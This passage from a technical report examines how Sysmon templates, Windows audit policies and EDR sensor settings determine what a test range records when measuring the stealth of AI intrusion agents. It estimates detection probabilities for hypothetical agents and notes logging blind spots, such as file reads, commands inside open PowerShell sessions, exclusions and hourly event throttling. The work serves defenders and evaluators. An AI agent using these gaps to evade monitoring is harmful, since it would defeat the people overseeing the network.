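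Hartong warns against using the exclusions-only variant in production without validation, since it generates a lot of data and may slow the machine. He advises against any production use of the research variant. Instead, he tells users to load it just before running the technique being studied and switch to a lighter file afterwards. A cyber range is closer to that research setting than to an office network, so an evaluator could reasonably accept the extra load during a run. The detection score would then measure how well a defender does with much richer records than most companies keep.

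The Defender supplement could mislead in the other direction. It has intentional gaps that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint is supposed to fill. On a range without that product, the supplement would leave some activity unrecorded, even though it comes from a project known for its breadth.

Hartong maps rules to MITRE's catalogue of techniques where he can, but he cautions that a mapping means only that a rule might log something that could lead to a detection. Sysmon can write the name of the matching rule into the record. If an organisation's SIEM rules depend on those names, replacing the template could stop those SIEM rules from firing even when the new template records the same events.

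All of these templates are meant to be adapted. Hartong calls every variant a starting point and strongly recommends tuning it for each environment. SwiftOnSecurity tells users to install the file, observe the results and exclude their own antivirus software, which would otherwise fill the log. The template is also designed for organisations that install software for the whole machine, and it monitors programs in users' own folders more closely. A range that installs software in those folders will therefore produce different records from the same file. Microsoft's *Enable and configure Sysmon in Windows* refers readers to both SwiftOnSecurity and Hartong and also tells them to test a configuration before deploying it broadly.

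A template's name identifies the file only loosely. By March 2025, GitHub users had forked SwiftOnSecurity's project 1,737 times. The original had last changed in July 2024, and Hartong's project in August 2024. If a later version of Sysmon adds an event class, an older template will have no filter for it, so the default applies. Comments in a file can also be unreliable. In a template that Perez published in March 2026, one event class is described in a comment as logging every event, but the filter below it keeps only a subset.

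### Measurements of what configurations record

Researchers have measured on real machines how Sysmon's settings affect the volume of data and cause records to be missed. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (Raesa, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) compares Sysmon with Velociraptor, an open-source tool that searches computers for traces of an intrusion. The comparison favours Velociraptor, and one of the researchers works for Velocidex, the company behind it.

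In a standard test on a Windows 11 virtual machine, researchers created a WMI subscription of the kind intruders use to keep access. Sysmon recorded no WMI events under what they call default settings, because events 19 to 21 need explicit configuration. Velociraptor found the subscription by reading the stored WMI objects directly, which confirms that the test had created it. This was a single test on one machine, but the missing events were caused by a setting, so repeating the test with the same configuration should give the same result.

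The Sysmon log grew to about 108 MB during the test, from which the researchers estimate 2.5 to 3 GB per endpoint per day. The test must have lasted roughly an hour for those figures to agree, so the daily estimate holds only if that busy hour was typical. Most of the data came from process and network events, but Sysmon records no network connections by default, which suggests that the machine used some other configuration, not named in the paper, for at least part of the test.

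In another case study in the same paper, a Windows 10 machine produced only 2.17 MB of Sysmon records in 24 hours, about one record a minute. The two daily figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which for 10,000 endpoints would mean about 22 GB a day versus at least 25 TB. Raesa and colleagues note that volume depends on both activity and configuration, but their results do not separate the two. Neither figure is a safe estimate for Sysmon in general, but an administrator who planned storage around the higher one would have a strong reason to filter.

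*Exploration of Enterprise Server Data to Assess Ease of Modeling System Behavior* (Altinisik, Sencar and colleagues, 2022) examines ten weeks of records from 46 Windows servers at a large healthcare organisation in early 2019. The organisation used a Sysmon rule set that, according to the paper, many others also use. The rules removed most process events that belonged to Windows itself or to regular activity and kept the unusual ones.

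The rules filtered network and registry events more strictly because these added the most volume. Sysmon logged a connection only when the program looked potentially suspicious or the port was linked to potentially harmful software, and it logged changes only to selected registry entries. Altinisik and colleagues accept that such filtering risks missing attack activity but consider it unavoidable in an organisation with thousands of machines. They had no unfiltered copy of the records, so they cannot tell how many events the rules removed or whether any were part of an attack.

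Filtering also affects detectors that look for rare behaviour. On average, 90% of the registry events and 30% of the process events had not appeared in previous weeks. A rule set that discards routine activity could raise these shares, because the events it keeps are unusual by design. Filtering cannot be the whole explanation, since the network events had also passed a strict filter and only 15% of them were new. Still, a detector that learned what is normal from one template's records could misjudge records from another.

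### Missing comparisons between templates

To measure how much the choice of template matters, an evaluator would ideally run the same attack under several templates, with the same detection rules, and count the alerts. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The comparisons above describe what the templates are designed to record, which does not necessarily determine how many attacks a detector catches with them.

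*Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021) describes the closest experiment. The researchers built two versions of a Windows client, one with default logging and one with a recommended configuration that added Sysmon and detailed logging of PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. They ran two scenarios ten times on each client, for 40 runs in total. Each attack began after 15 minutes, with three minutes idle between steps.

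After each run, the researchers applied the same public detection rules to the logs, discarded alerts that the attack had not caused, and matched each remaining alert to the attack step that triggered it. They kept the rules and the attack fixed and varied the logging, as a test of templates should. But they added Sysmon and PowerShell logging at the same time, so the results cannot separate Sysmon's contribution from PowerShell's. They also compared having Sysmon with not having it, which is a much larger change than replacing one template with another.

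Related work has compared other parts of the logging chain. JeNaye (2021), in *Quality Over Quantity*, tested recommended Windows audit policies on malware. *Beyond Collection* (2026) covers 50 software vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code remotely and compares three standards for naming and arranging log fields. It reports significant differences in how well the standards captured signs of an attack, and describes the effectiveness of logging frameworks as understudied. This result makes it plausible that Sysmon templates also differ in detection, but doesn't show by how much.

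An evaluator could test templates by replay, recording a run with the research variant and then working out which records each template would have kept. Replay would suit this test because Sysmon's filters mostly check fields that also appear in the finished record. The calculation would miss any events that Sysmon lost because of the heavier logging.

### Why "Sysmon was installed" says little

The security company TrustedSec reports in *Updating the Sysmon Community Guide* that its incident responders still regularly find customers with no usable records, or with so many that the useful ones are hard to find. TrustedSec considers this a configuration problem and expects that building Sysmon into Windows will not solve it alone.

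Sysmon records when its service starts or stops and when internal errors occur, which may happen under heavy load. It also writes an event when its configuration changes, and the community guide's page *Sysmon events* explains that this event includes a hash of the settings file if the administrator used one. The hash can show whether two machines loaded exactly the same file, which a template's name cannot. The event does not cover every way of changing the settings, so copies of the active configuration from before and after a run are safer evidence.

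The operators of two ranges could both truthfully report that Sysmon was installed on every host, even if the defender was much more likely to detect the same agent on one range than on the other. Agent B from the previous chapter, for example, acted mostly through internal connections. On a range with Sysmon's default settings, only its process launches would leave records, and the defender would detect it with probability 0.36. Microsoft's minimal example configuration has empty exclude filters for process creation, network connections and file creation, so the connections would leave records too, and the probability would rise to 0.96.

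## Windows audit policy

Sysmon has no event type for logins, so its templates rely on Windows' built-in auditing to record them in the Security log. Administrators control what that log records through the audit policy, a group of settings on every Windows machine. Gross and Marrs, in *How Logging Strategies Can Affect Cyber Investigations w/ Kiersten & James*, describe a lab test that shows why an evaluator needs to know about both Sysmon and the audit policy. They ran the same password spray, an attack that tries a few likely passwords on user accounts, against hosts with three logging setups (Windows' default policy, an enhanced policy and Sysmon). The default policy recorded the attack, but Sysmon did not.

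### Categories, subcategories and outcomes

Windows sorts security events into nine categories, such as account management and object access, and divides these into subcategories. Microsoft's *Audit Policy Recommendations* lists 56 subcategories. For each one, an administrator can record successes, failures, both or neither. A login with the wrong password, for example, is a failure.

Password guessing produces mostly failed logins. Microsoft suggests measuring how many are normal on a network and raising an alert when the count exceeds that level, which works only if the hosts record failures. Windows 10 has recorded them by default since version 1809. Earlier versions recorded only successes by default, so a range built from an old disk image could miss thousands of failed guesses and record only the successful one.

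The audit policy can't turn individual events within a subcategory on or off. According to an older Microsoft reference page, the subcategory Other Logon/Logoff Events records detected replay attacks, in which an intruder resends captured login data, but also every locked workstation and every screen saver that starts. An administrator who wants to log replay attacks has to log these other events too, though the collection software can remove them later. Windows leaves this subcategory off by default. Sysmon's filters are much finer, since they can exclude a single program by name.

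### Access lists on individual objects

Windows records access to a file or registry key only if the subcategory is on and the object's system access control list (SACL) contains a matching entry. The entry specifies whose access to record, which kind of access (reading or deleting, for example), and whether to record successes, failures or both.

Suppose a program tries to read a payroll file. Windows checks whether the user has permission, then looks in the file's SACL for an entry that covers the user, the kind of access and the outcome. It writes a record to the Security log only if it finds such an entry and the File System subcategory is on for the same outcome.

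Two ranges with identical audit policies can record different file activity if their system access control lists (SACLs) differ. Active Directory, the central directory of users and computers in a Windows network, also needs both audit policies and SACLs, according to Splunk's *Configuring Windows event logs for Enterprise Security use*. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (Berlin, Slater and Saxe, 2015) adds that Windows firewall settings partly control the logging of network events. An evaluator who saves only the audit policy therefore has an incomplete account of what the host could record.

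### The policy in force

Administrators of a company network usually distribute audit settings from a central server through Group Policy. Windows normally applies the machine's local settings first and the domain's settings afterwards, so the domain's value wins when they conflict. If an evaluator turns on an audit subcategory by hand on one host, the next Group Policy update may turn it off again. In the notes to their public detection rule *Windows Event Auditing Disabled*, neu5ron and Bencherchali recommend disabling local policy processing so that nobody can override the domain by editing settings on the machine. They warn that this can interfere with one-off changes.

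Windows also retains an older form of audit policy that has one setting per category, while the newer "advanced" form has one per subcategory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Windows event logging and forwarding* warns that advanced settings may override the older ones and advises administrators to migrate them carefully. A machine with both could record less than its administrator expects.

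NVISO's *Validate your Windows Audit Policy Configuration with KQL* (2024) advises organisations not only to configure an audit policy but also to check that Windows has applied it correctly and consistently. On a single machine, `auditpol /get /category:*` lists the settings in force, and an evaluator can save its output before and after a run. Windows also records successful changes to the audit policy by default, so the Security log may show a change made between the two saves.

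Forwarding software cannot make up for a missing audit setting because it only sends events that the device has already recorded. Microsoft describes its own forwarding system as passive and tells administrators to enable event generation on each device.

### Command lines and PowerShell

Windows records a new process in the Security log as event 4688. According to Exabeam's *Enable Process Creation Events to Track Malware*, this event is off by default, and an administrator has to enable success auditing for the Audit Process Creation subcategory to get it. Perez points out that the event still omits the command line unless the administrator enables a second setting.

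Elastic's *Audit Process Creation and Command Line* gives the location of both settings. The setting that logs process creation is in the advanced audit policy, and "Include command line in process creation events" is in a different branch of Group Policy. The second setting has no effect on its own, because without the first, Windows has no event to add the command line to.

PowerShell has its own logging settings, also outside the audit policy, and writes to a different log. Lecture notes from samsclass.info describe three kinds of record. Module logging (event 4103) records which PowerShell modules a user invoked. Script block logging (event 4104) records the code PowerShell executed, both in its disguised form and after decoding. Transcription saves a text copy of the whole session to disk.

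Script block logging also records code that never exists as a file, such as a script the intruder downloads straight into memory. For this reason, Splunk recommends it as one of the most important Windows log sources. It helps only if the administrator has enabled it and the record reaches a detector, so the lecture notes' claim that attackers cannot hide from it is too strong.

### One process at three levels of detail

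Suppose that a word processor starts PowerShell to run a script called `update.ps1`. The audit settings determine what the Security log contains about this.

| Setting | Record in the Security log | What a detector can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Process creation not audited | None | Nothing; the log looks the same as if the launch had not happened |
| Audited without the command line | Time, host, user, login session, `powershell.exe`, and the word processor as parent | A word processor started a scripting tool, which is suspicious, but its purpose is unknown |
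| Audited with the command line | The same, plus `powershell.exe -File C:\Reports\update.ps1` | Which script PowerShell was told to run, and whether other hosts ran one with the same name |

The rule from the first chapter, which looks for a word processor starting an unexpected program, can fire at the second and third levels because it needs only the program and its parent. A rule that searches the command line can fire only at the third level. Yamato Security's *Hayabusa Rules*, a collection of detection rules for Windows logs, explains its format with such a rule, which matches event 4688 if the command line begins with a given word. In the detection formula, r rises from zero to about one between the first two levels, but f remains zero for a command-line rule until the administrator adds the command line.

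A missing command line can also cause false alarms. Many rules combine a suspicious pattern with a list of harmless exceptions. If the pattern uses the program's name but the exceptions use the command line, no exception can match, and the rule fires on every ordinary launch of that program.

The command line matters more for an AI intrusion agent than for a person clicking through windows, because the agent works mainly through a command shell. If each command starts a new shell, the records at the second level may show the same program and parent dozens of times, with little to distinguish a harmless directory listing from an attempt to create an account. If the agent runs a script, even the third level records only the script's name and not its contents, which only script block logging would add. A command that runs inside an open PowerShell session may start no process, in which case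 event 4688 will not record it at any level.

### Defaults and published baselines

Microsoft publishes three sets of audit settings: the Windows defaults, a baseline and a stronger version. The table compares them for some of the subcategories most relevant to an intrusion. A dash means Microsoft's list has no entry.

| Subcategory | Default | Baseline | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logon | Both | Both | Both |
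| Credential validation | Neither | Success | Both |
| User account management | Success | Success | Both |
| Process creation | Neither | Success | Both |
| Special logon (privileged accounts) | Success | Success | Both |
| Changes to the audit policy | Success | Both | Both |
| File shares | – | – | – |
| Registry | – | – | – |
| Network connections (Filtering Platform Connection) | – | – | – |

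The baseline adds process creation, the largest gap in the defaults. The stronger version mostly adds failed attempts in this table. That would help against an intruder who guesses passwords or lacks permissions, but a program that starts successfully leaves the same record under the baseline and the stronger version. Of the 56 subcategories, 32 have no entry in any column, including all those under object access, directory service access and privilege use.

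These differences would change the measured stealth of the two invented agents from the chapter on unrecorded activity. Agent A mostly launches processes, and agent B mostly makes internal connections. On a range that relies on the Security log alone, the default policy would record neither kind of action, so the defender would never detect either agent. With Microsoft's baseline or its stronger version, the defender would detect agent A with probability 0.89 and agent B with probability 0.36.

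The result changes if each connection includes a login, as when an agent moves from one host to the next with a stolen password. Windows records logins by default on the host that receives them, so the default policy would give detection probabilities of 0.20 for agent A and 0.93 for agent B. Adding the baseline's process records would raise these to 0.91 and 0.96. Under the baseline, agent B is therefore stealthier than agent A if its connections don't involve logins, but more conspicuous if they do.

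Microsoft recommends its baseline for computers that "aren't known to be under active, successful attack" and advises organisations with higher security needs to consider more aggressive policies. A cyber range is under attack by design. An evaluator who applies the baseline to one is measuring how well an ordinary office would detect an intruder. That may be the right thing to measure, but it does not show what a well-prepared defender would see.

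Other baselines call for more auditing of object access. The benchmarks of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, and the STIG, the US Defense Department's security settings for its own computers, both call for auditing file shares and removable storage, and both include the command line in process events. An agent that copies documents from a file server would leave more evidence under either baseline than under Microsoft's stronger settings.

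The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends using Sysmon in addition to the built-in auditing because Sysmon gives greater visibility. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a companion guide by the centre and partner agencies, recommends adding log sources to a SIEM gradually instead of all at once. Two organisations following this advice could send very different records to their detectors because one started a year earlier.

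The lists overlap enough for people to treat them as interchangeable, but vendors and tool developers have compared them in detail. Splunk's *A Data-Driven Approach to Windows Advanced Audit Policy* compares Microsoft's recommendations with the CIS benchmarks and guides from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the US National Security Agency to find which settings differ. A report that a range "followed best practice for Windows logging" could refer to any of these guides.

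### How many public rules can fire

Sigma is an open format for detection rules, which software translates into searches for a particular SIEM. Each rule specifies the kind of record it requires, so one can count the rules that a given audit policy makes usable.

Yamato Security, a security community, publishes EnableWindowsLogSettings, a set of scripts and guidance for configuring Windows logs. According to an outside summary, DEV.co's *EnableWindowsLogSettings*, the default settings support only about 10–20% of Sigma rules, while Yamato Security claims about 75% with its full configuration of the built-in logs. The project was last updated in October 2025.

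A separate set of rule counts makes these percentages plausible. Security Onion's *Sigma Logsource Coverage*, part of the manual for a free monitoring system, lists the number of rules for each kind of record as of mid-2026. About 2,550 of the Windows rules have at least medium severity. The calculation below starts with the logs Windows writes by default and adds one kind of record at a time.

| Records available | Rules with a usable source | Share |
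|---|---|---|
| Windows' ordinary logs | 266 | 10% |
| Plus process creation | 1,563 | 61% |
| Plus PowerShell script and module logging | 1,737 | 68% |
| Plus registry changes | 1,998 | 78% |

Process creation alone accounts for about half of all the rules, but these figures are upper estimates. Some rules for the Security log depend on audit settings that are off by default, so the first row is too high. Some process rules use fields that event 4688 lacks, such as a hash of the program file, and many others require the command line. Registry records require SACLs on the right keys as well as the enabled subcategory. Security Onion users depend less on these settings because its standard EDR agent supplies process and registry records independently of the audit policy.

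The rules also work only if their field names match those in the logs. Sigma's process rules use the field names in Sysmon's process-creation records, which differ from those in event 4688. Yamato Security therefore publishes converted copies of the process and registry rules that work on the built-in logs. On a range without such a conversion, the rules would not fire even if the records were complete.

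DEV.co adds that Sysmon makes 1,382 more rules usable beyond the 75%. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because if 1,382 rules were the remaining quarter, the total would be more than 5,500, whereas *Mind the Gaps* (Takahashi and Mathis, 2025) describes a collection of over 4,000. The 1,382 figure probably covers every rule that can read Sysmon's records, including many that could use event 4688 instead.

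Takahashi and Mathis present two tools that let an evaluator replace such estimates with a result for a particular machine. WELA reads the current audit settings and reports which Sigma rules they can support. EventLog-Baseline-Guide compares published baselines and shows how each affects rule coverage. Rule coverage is not a detection rate, since a hundred rules may cover variants of one technique and an intruder may use none of them. But if coverage is low, an undetected run may be little evidence of the agent's stealth.

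### Volume and the case for a narrow policy

Harness (2021) notes in *Criticality of Advanced Audit Policy in Early Detection of Cyber Attack* that Windows 11 installs with most audit policies disabled, and that administrators may find a stricter framework hard to justify unless somebody identifies specific benefits. The drawbacks of changing the defaults are easier to see, because every added subcategory takes up storage and may produce more alerts to review.

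JeNaye compared how well malware is detected under Microsoft's default, baseline and stronger audit policies, and objects that Microsoft does not explain what each policy is best suited for or how it arrived at them. JeNaye also rejects the common advice to log everything and sort it out later as neither feasible nor prudent with limited resources, and argues for quality over quantity, as the study's title puts it. This fits the Sigma counts, in which one subcategory makes more rules usable than all the others together. The advice is weaker for a cyber range, which has to bear the extra load only during a run.

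Berlin and colleagues faced the same trade-off in 2015, when they tested whether the built-in audit logs could detect malware without additional sensors. They wrote that turning on all logging would quickly overwhelm ordinary storage and noticeably slow the monitored computers. They therefore recorded only process launches and the writing, deletion and execution of files and registry entries. They left out all reading, and network events, which their test environment could not handle properly.

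On four office machines, this narrower policy still produced 300,000 to 600,000 events per computer per day, or 100–200 MB. The busiest days produced about twice as much. At that rate, 10,000 computers would produce 1–2 TB a day, although the logs compressed to a sixteenth of their size for long-term storage. A single machine with Windows' default log size of 20 MB would lose its oldest records within about two to five hours. None of the users noticed a slower computer, so the load was acceptable once the researchers had removed the noisiest classes.

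The researchers ran about 20,000 programs, most of them malicious, for an average of four minutes each on Windows 7 virtual machines and trained a statistical model on the resulting logs. The model detected 83% of the malware with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and caught 78% of the malware that antivirus products had missed. A narrow policy can therefore support good detection of the activity it was designed to record. But if 0.1% of all four-minute periods triggered a false alarm, a network of 1,000 computers would produce about 360 false alarms a day.

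Berlin and colleagues left out read events, reasoning that nearly all malicious behavior modifies the system in some way, but they named reconnaissance as a notable exception. That exception matters more for an AI intrusion agent, which may spend much of a run listing folders, reading settings files and looking for passwords. Their policy would record the programs the agent started but not the files it read.

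## Sensor settings in commercial endpoint detection products

Commercial EDR products have no equivalent of a Sysmon file or an audit policy, which an evaluator can read to work out which events a Windows host should record. The vendor decides most of what the sensor collects. Customers can adjust that collection, but their settings don't show what the vendor chose.

### How an EDR sensor differs from an open log source

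Sysmon only records events, while an EDR product also analyzes them, partly on the vendor's servers, and may act on the results. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes how leading products that once relied on customer-configured rules now supplement or replace them with the vendor's own AI components. Customers can adjust such a component only coarsely, for instance by turning it off or exempting an account, and they cannot see why it acted.

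An evaluator can rerun SIEM rules on saved records but usually cannot rerun a vendor's cloud analysis, so comparing two EDR configurations generally requires repeating the attack. The agent may take a different path the second time, and the product may have changed between runs, which makes the configurations harder to compare.

Vendors change their products through updates and new defaults. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, organisations that set up Defender for Endpoint on or after 16 August 2020 start with fully automatic responses, while earlier customers start with responses that need approval. For the default setting of a rule against password theft, Microsoft's *Is attack surface reduction part of Windows?* describes a change to block mode, but its *Attack surface reduction rules reference* lists the rule as not configured.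 A report that a range used "default settings" is therefore incomplete without a date.

An EDR product presents its data in several places that hold different information. Defender customers can search up to 30 days of raw events, view one device's timeline, or look at alerts and incidents, which are groups of related alerts. Prinos and Brush note that the alert tables contain different details from the raw events. They also collected logs directly from each host because some events did not reliably reach the searchable store. Defender also writes some events to a log channel on the host, where other monitoring software such as Wazuh can read them.

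The score can depend heavily on which of these places the evaluator checks. In the ManageEngine test mentioned in the first chapter, AV-Comparatives found telemetry for 13 of 14 attack steps, but not all of those steps raised an alert.

### Attempts to find out what the products record

Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) ran four attack scenarios against eleven commercial products for *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, which they described as the first study of its kind. According to Prinos and Brush's summary, most products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. Karantzas and Patsakis cautioned that customised rules could change the results significantly, depending on the defenders' experience. The products have changed considerably since then, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

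According to Prinos and Brush, Virkud and colleagues found in 2024 that the detection rule sets of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic covered about 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. Products that covered the same technique did not necessarily cover the same real attacks.

The EDR Telemetry Project, an open community effort on GitHub, compares which event classes endpoint detection products record. Contributors perform controlled actions on a machine and check which raw records appear. Uptycs, one of the vendors, explains that the score combines a weight for each event class's importance with a status value, which depends on whether the sensor records the class by default, takes it from the operating system's logs or needs an additional setting.

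In the EDR Telemetry Project's first macOS comparison, published in March 2026, the security company Phorion scored 35 of 42.7 possible points, Elastic 16.55, CrowdStrike 14.6 and Microsoft's Defender 13.7. These figures come from *#1 in the EDR Telemetry Project*, which was published by Phorion, the top scorer. One advantage Phorion claims is that it records all file access, which most vendors avoid because of the volume. The scores are specific to each operating system, so the macOS ranking does not show how the same vendors' Windows sensors compare.

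Prinos and Brush object that the EDR Telemetry Project tests only default configurations and therefore cannot show the effect of tuning. The project's FAQ, as quoted in Magonia's *EDR Telemetry Project*, similarly describes a focus on "out-of-the-box events". The scoring seems less strict. Magonia's *Why the EDR Telemetry Project is Misleading* quotes a category for records that a product can collect but that are "not ON by default", and reports that they earn the same credit as fully implemented ones. A range could therefore run a high-scoring product at its default settings and still lack records that earned it points.

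Magonia, a persistent critic of the project, mainly objects that a record can earn full credit even if analysts cannot write a detection rule for it. According to the project's GitHub page, the data do not measure detection. The evidence behind the entries also varies. The project's owner, tsale (2026), merged a set of macOS entries into one request without giving the product version or the original test method. Aegrah (2026) supplied evidence when requesting four more event classes for Elastic's Linux sensor. Changes like these can alter a product's score even when the product has not changed.

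The scores are useful for finding likely gaps, but an evaluator still has to test the actual range. In Anvilogic's *What Your EDR Doesn’t See...Kostas Drops Receipts from the Telemetry Trenches*, the project's co-founder also recommends that security teams run small scripted attack tests to confirm that a product records the activity they care about.

### Settings that change what is visible

Customers can influence an EDR product's records and alerts in several ways.

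| Setting | What it controls | Possible effect on a stealth score |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or block mode | Whether the product stops an action or only notes it | A block may end the run early, and some rules alert only when they block |
| Exclusions | Which files, programs or records the product ignores | Excluded activity raises no alert |
| Optional event collection | Whether high-volume classes such as file access leave records | An agent that mostly reads files looks stealthier when this is off |
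| Cloud protection | Whether the vendor's servers help judge activity | Detection may change between runs |
| Automation level | Whether the product responds without approval | The agent may lose access partway through the attack |

Defender's attack surface reduction rules block or audit behaviour that attackers commonly abuse, and one of them covers Office programs that start other programs. If a word processor tries to start a calculator, this rule prevents it in block mode. In audit mode, the rule lets the calculator start and records what it would have blocked. Microsoft's reference lists no EDR alert for this rule in either mode, so the rule itself adds nothing to an alert count. A similar rule for Adobe Reader does raise an EDR alert, but only in block mode and on devices whose cloud block level is set to "High+". If Adobe Reader started the calculator, that rule could raise an alert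 on one range and none on another, although both have Defender and the rule enabled.

Exclusions can remove the record as well as the alert. Microsoft says that Defender neither blocks nor audits a file or process that an administrator has excluded from these rules. Other products allow exclusions that affect only the records. According to Kaspersky's *EDR Expert (on-premise) telemetry exclusions*, an administrator can improve performance by stopping the sensor from sending network data for a chosen application. Exclusions need particular care on a cyber range, because the operators may exclude the software that controls the hosts. If the agent's commands run through that software, the agent's activity may go unrecorded too.

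The automation level in Microsoft's product matters most when no staff are there to approve actions. With full automation, the product acts on its own findings. With semi-automation, some actions wait for approval and expire after seven days, so they never happen on a range without staff. With no automation, the automatic investigation doesn't run.

These settings produce too many combinations to test. Prinos and Brush count more than 100 baseline settings in Defender for Endpoint alone, which would give over 10³⁰ configurations even if each could only be on or off. Published product tests may not show which configuration a vendor used. MITRE's public evaluations attach modifiers to some detections, including those that followed a configuration change. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses these modifiers. But Prinos and Brush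 complain that the public results do not show what the vendors changed.

### The Horizon3.ai experiment

Prinos and Brush ran one of the few experiments that show in detail how a commercial EDR product's own reporting affects a measurement. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attack tool used in the study. The company could benefit from evidence that Microsoft's product misses NodeZero's actions, but outsiders can check some of the study's explanations against Microsoft's documentation.

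The study was designed to compare AI defenders, not to measure stealth. The lab had seven Windows hosts and one Linux host in an intentionally vulnerable practice network called Game of Active Directory. In each round, a language model chose security policies, a program installed them, and NodeZero attacked the network for one to two hours. The defending side used Microsoft Defender XDR, which combines Defender for Endpoint with related security tools.

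Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B played the defender in four paired experiments. Each pair began with a shared baseline test without added policies. The 20 penetration tests (four baselines and 16 later tests) ran over nine days and produced 2,388 attacker actions and about 207,000 defensive records.

The study reports that Defender detected between 86% and 100% of events in the tabulated tests. Those events must include records other than the attacker's actions, because one baseline contains 3,479 events, more than the number of actions NodeZero took in the entire campaign. The percentages therefore don't measure how often Defender detected the attacker, and the results for individual rules are more informative.

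| | Credential-theft rule | Remote-command rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the memory of LSASS, the Windows service that checks logins | Block programs started through two remote administration tools |
| Matching NodeZero actions | 370 | 66 |
| Events from the rule | 55 (15%) | 47 (71%) |
| Most common trigger | `svchost.exe`, an ordinary Windows process (38 events) | WMI processes that NodeZero had started (19 events) |
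| Events within 60 seconds of a matching action | 0 | 0 |

Most of the credential-theft rule's 55 events came from benign Windows processes and did not correspond to attacker actions, so they do not show that the rule caught 15% of the attempts. The remote-command rule did better, because many of its events came from processes NodeZero had created.

The counts are somewhat uncertain. The paper attributes 69% of the credential-theft events to `svchost.exe` in one passage and 89% in a later one. The text reports 102 events from the two rules, but a table of all the tests with policies lists 51 blocks. The second figure is exactly half the first, which could mean that one count includes duplicates, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

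Some of these results are less surprising given Microsoft's reference, which advises customers to ignore `svchost.exe` blocks from the credential-theft rule and says the rule deliberately drops reports of duplicate blocks. The reference also calls the rule unnecessary on machines with LSA protection, a separate Windows safeguard for the same service. The final configuration included both the rule and LSA protection in seven of the eight experiments, so the study provides little evidence of how well the rule works alone.

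Neither rule raises an EDR alert in any mode, according to the same reference. Even if both rules had blocked every matching action, a stealth score based only on alerts would not have counted those blocks in the defender's favor.

The experiment also departed from the recommended setup by disabling cloud-delivered protection, which Prinos and Brush report doing because Microsoft changes it independently of the experiment. That was a sensible control, but Microsoft requires cloud protection for attack surface reduction rules, and CISA lists it among the preparations for them. The rules evidently still produced events, though they may have behaved differently than they would in a supported installation.

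### Throttled events and missing matches

Microsoft limits how many events from these rules appear in the searchable store. According to Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity*, the store shows only unique processes in each hour, and the event's timestamp is the time of the first occurrence that hour.

Suppose a Windows service triggers the credential-theft rule at 10:05 during normal work. An intruder then causes the same service to trigger it at 10:20 and again at 10:40. The store contains one event, timed 10:05. An evaluator who searches within a minute of either attacker action finds nothing, although the rule fired both times. If the intruder entered the network at 10:10, the only event appears to precede the attack, which would make the time to detection negative.

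Prinos and Brush say throttling explains why no rule event fell within 60 seconds of a matching action, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They interpret Microsoft's limit as one event per hour for each process. NodeZero's commands created new WMI processes, so under that interpretation each should have produced its own event with the correct time. The median gap between actions and events was 8 to 24 minutes, which they call a delay, but throttling would make a repeated event look too early.

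For the credential-theft rule, a simpler explanation is that most of its events were unrelated to NodeZero. Prinos and Brush warn that an absence of matches can mean either that a rule fired on the wrong processes or that it fired on the right ones but the store reported them only once an hour. They recommend checking which process triggered each event and comparing the result with the attacker's log. Replay cannot recover the throttled events if the evaluator saved only the contents of the searchable store.

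Prinos and Brush also tried to estimate how many successful interventions Defender fails to report. NodeZero's log contained 15 actions in which it delivered a program but something prevented the program from running. For 13 of them, Defender's records showed a block on the same host within five minutes. The study's claim that 13% of interventions are missing from the records is therefore based on the other two. The 95% confidence interval for that percentage is about 2% to 40%. Defender recorded hundreds of blocks in some tests, so a few of the 13 matches could be coincidences.

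### Automatic containment and vendor-side drift

Defender can respond to a suspected intrusion by containing a user account, which means blocking its access to other machines. Defender then logs an event when the account tries, for example, to open a shared file. This containment produced far more blocks than the policies the AI defenders had chosen. In the study's 16 tests with policies, there were 4,707 containment events and 51 blocks by attack surface reduction rules.

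Containment events rose from 111 in a baseline test on 18 May 2026 to 991 in another on 20 May, although neither the team nor an agent had changed Defender's configuration. Some kinds of containment event also appeared for the first time during this period. Prinos and Brush attribute the increase to changes in the vendor's automatic behaviour.

Leftover alerts are another plausible cause. Early in the project, alerts from previous runs accumulated until Defender classified the hosts as high-risk and then disrupted the next attacks sooner. The researchers introduced a full clean-up between runs only after both of these baselines. The experiments that started from the 18 May baseline included five more attacks, some of which may have happened before 20 May.

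The event count may also exaggerate the change. When containment occurred in the tests with policies, it affected essentially one account, the one NodeZero first used to enter the network. One decision to contain that account could produce hundreds of events if NodeZero kept trying to use it, so the increase from 111 to 991 does not necessarily mean that Defender made nine times as many decisions.

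A later pair of tests offers better evidence that the results vary for reasons other than configuration. In the last experiment, which followed the introduction of the clean-up, Cisco's model chose only to leave LSA protection disabled, as it was in the baseline. Containment events of the main kinds nevertheless rose from 71 to 924. The clean-up makes leftover alerts a less likely explanation, but the researchers could release contained users only by hand, and NodeZero did not take exactly the same path each time. Behaviour can therefore vary greatly under a fixed configuration, but the tests do not show how much of the variation comes from Microsoft.

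Testing agent A on Monday and agent B on Wednesday is therefore risky for a stealth comparison, even if the settings are identical. Alternating the agents would spread any drift more evenly between them. Resetting the hosts alone is not enough, because Defender keeps alerts and risk scores in the cloud. Prinos and Brush also recommend reporting the vendor's automatic actions separately from those of the configured policies. Their results cover one lab, one EDR product and one attack tool, and do not establish whether they apply to attackers based on language models.

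### Why blocking confounds stealth

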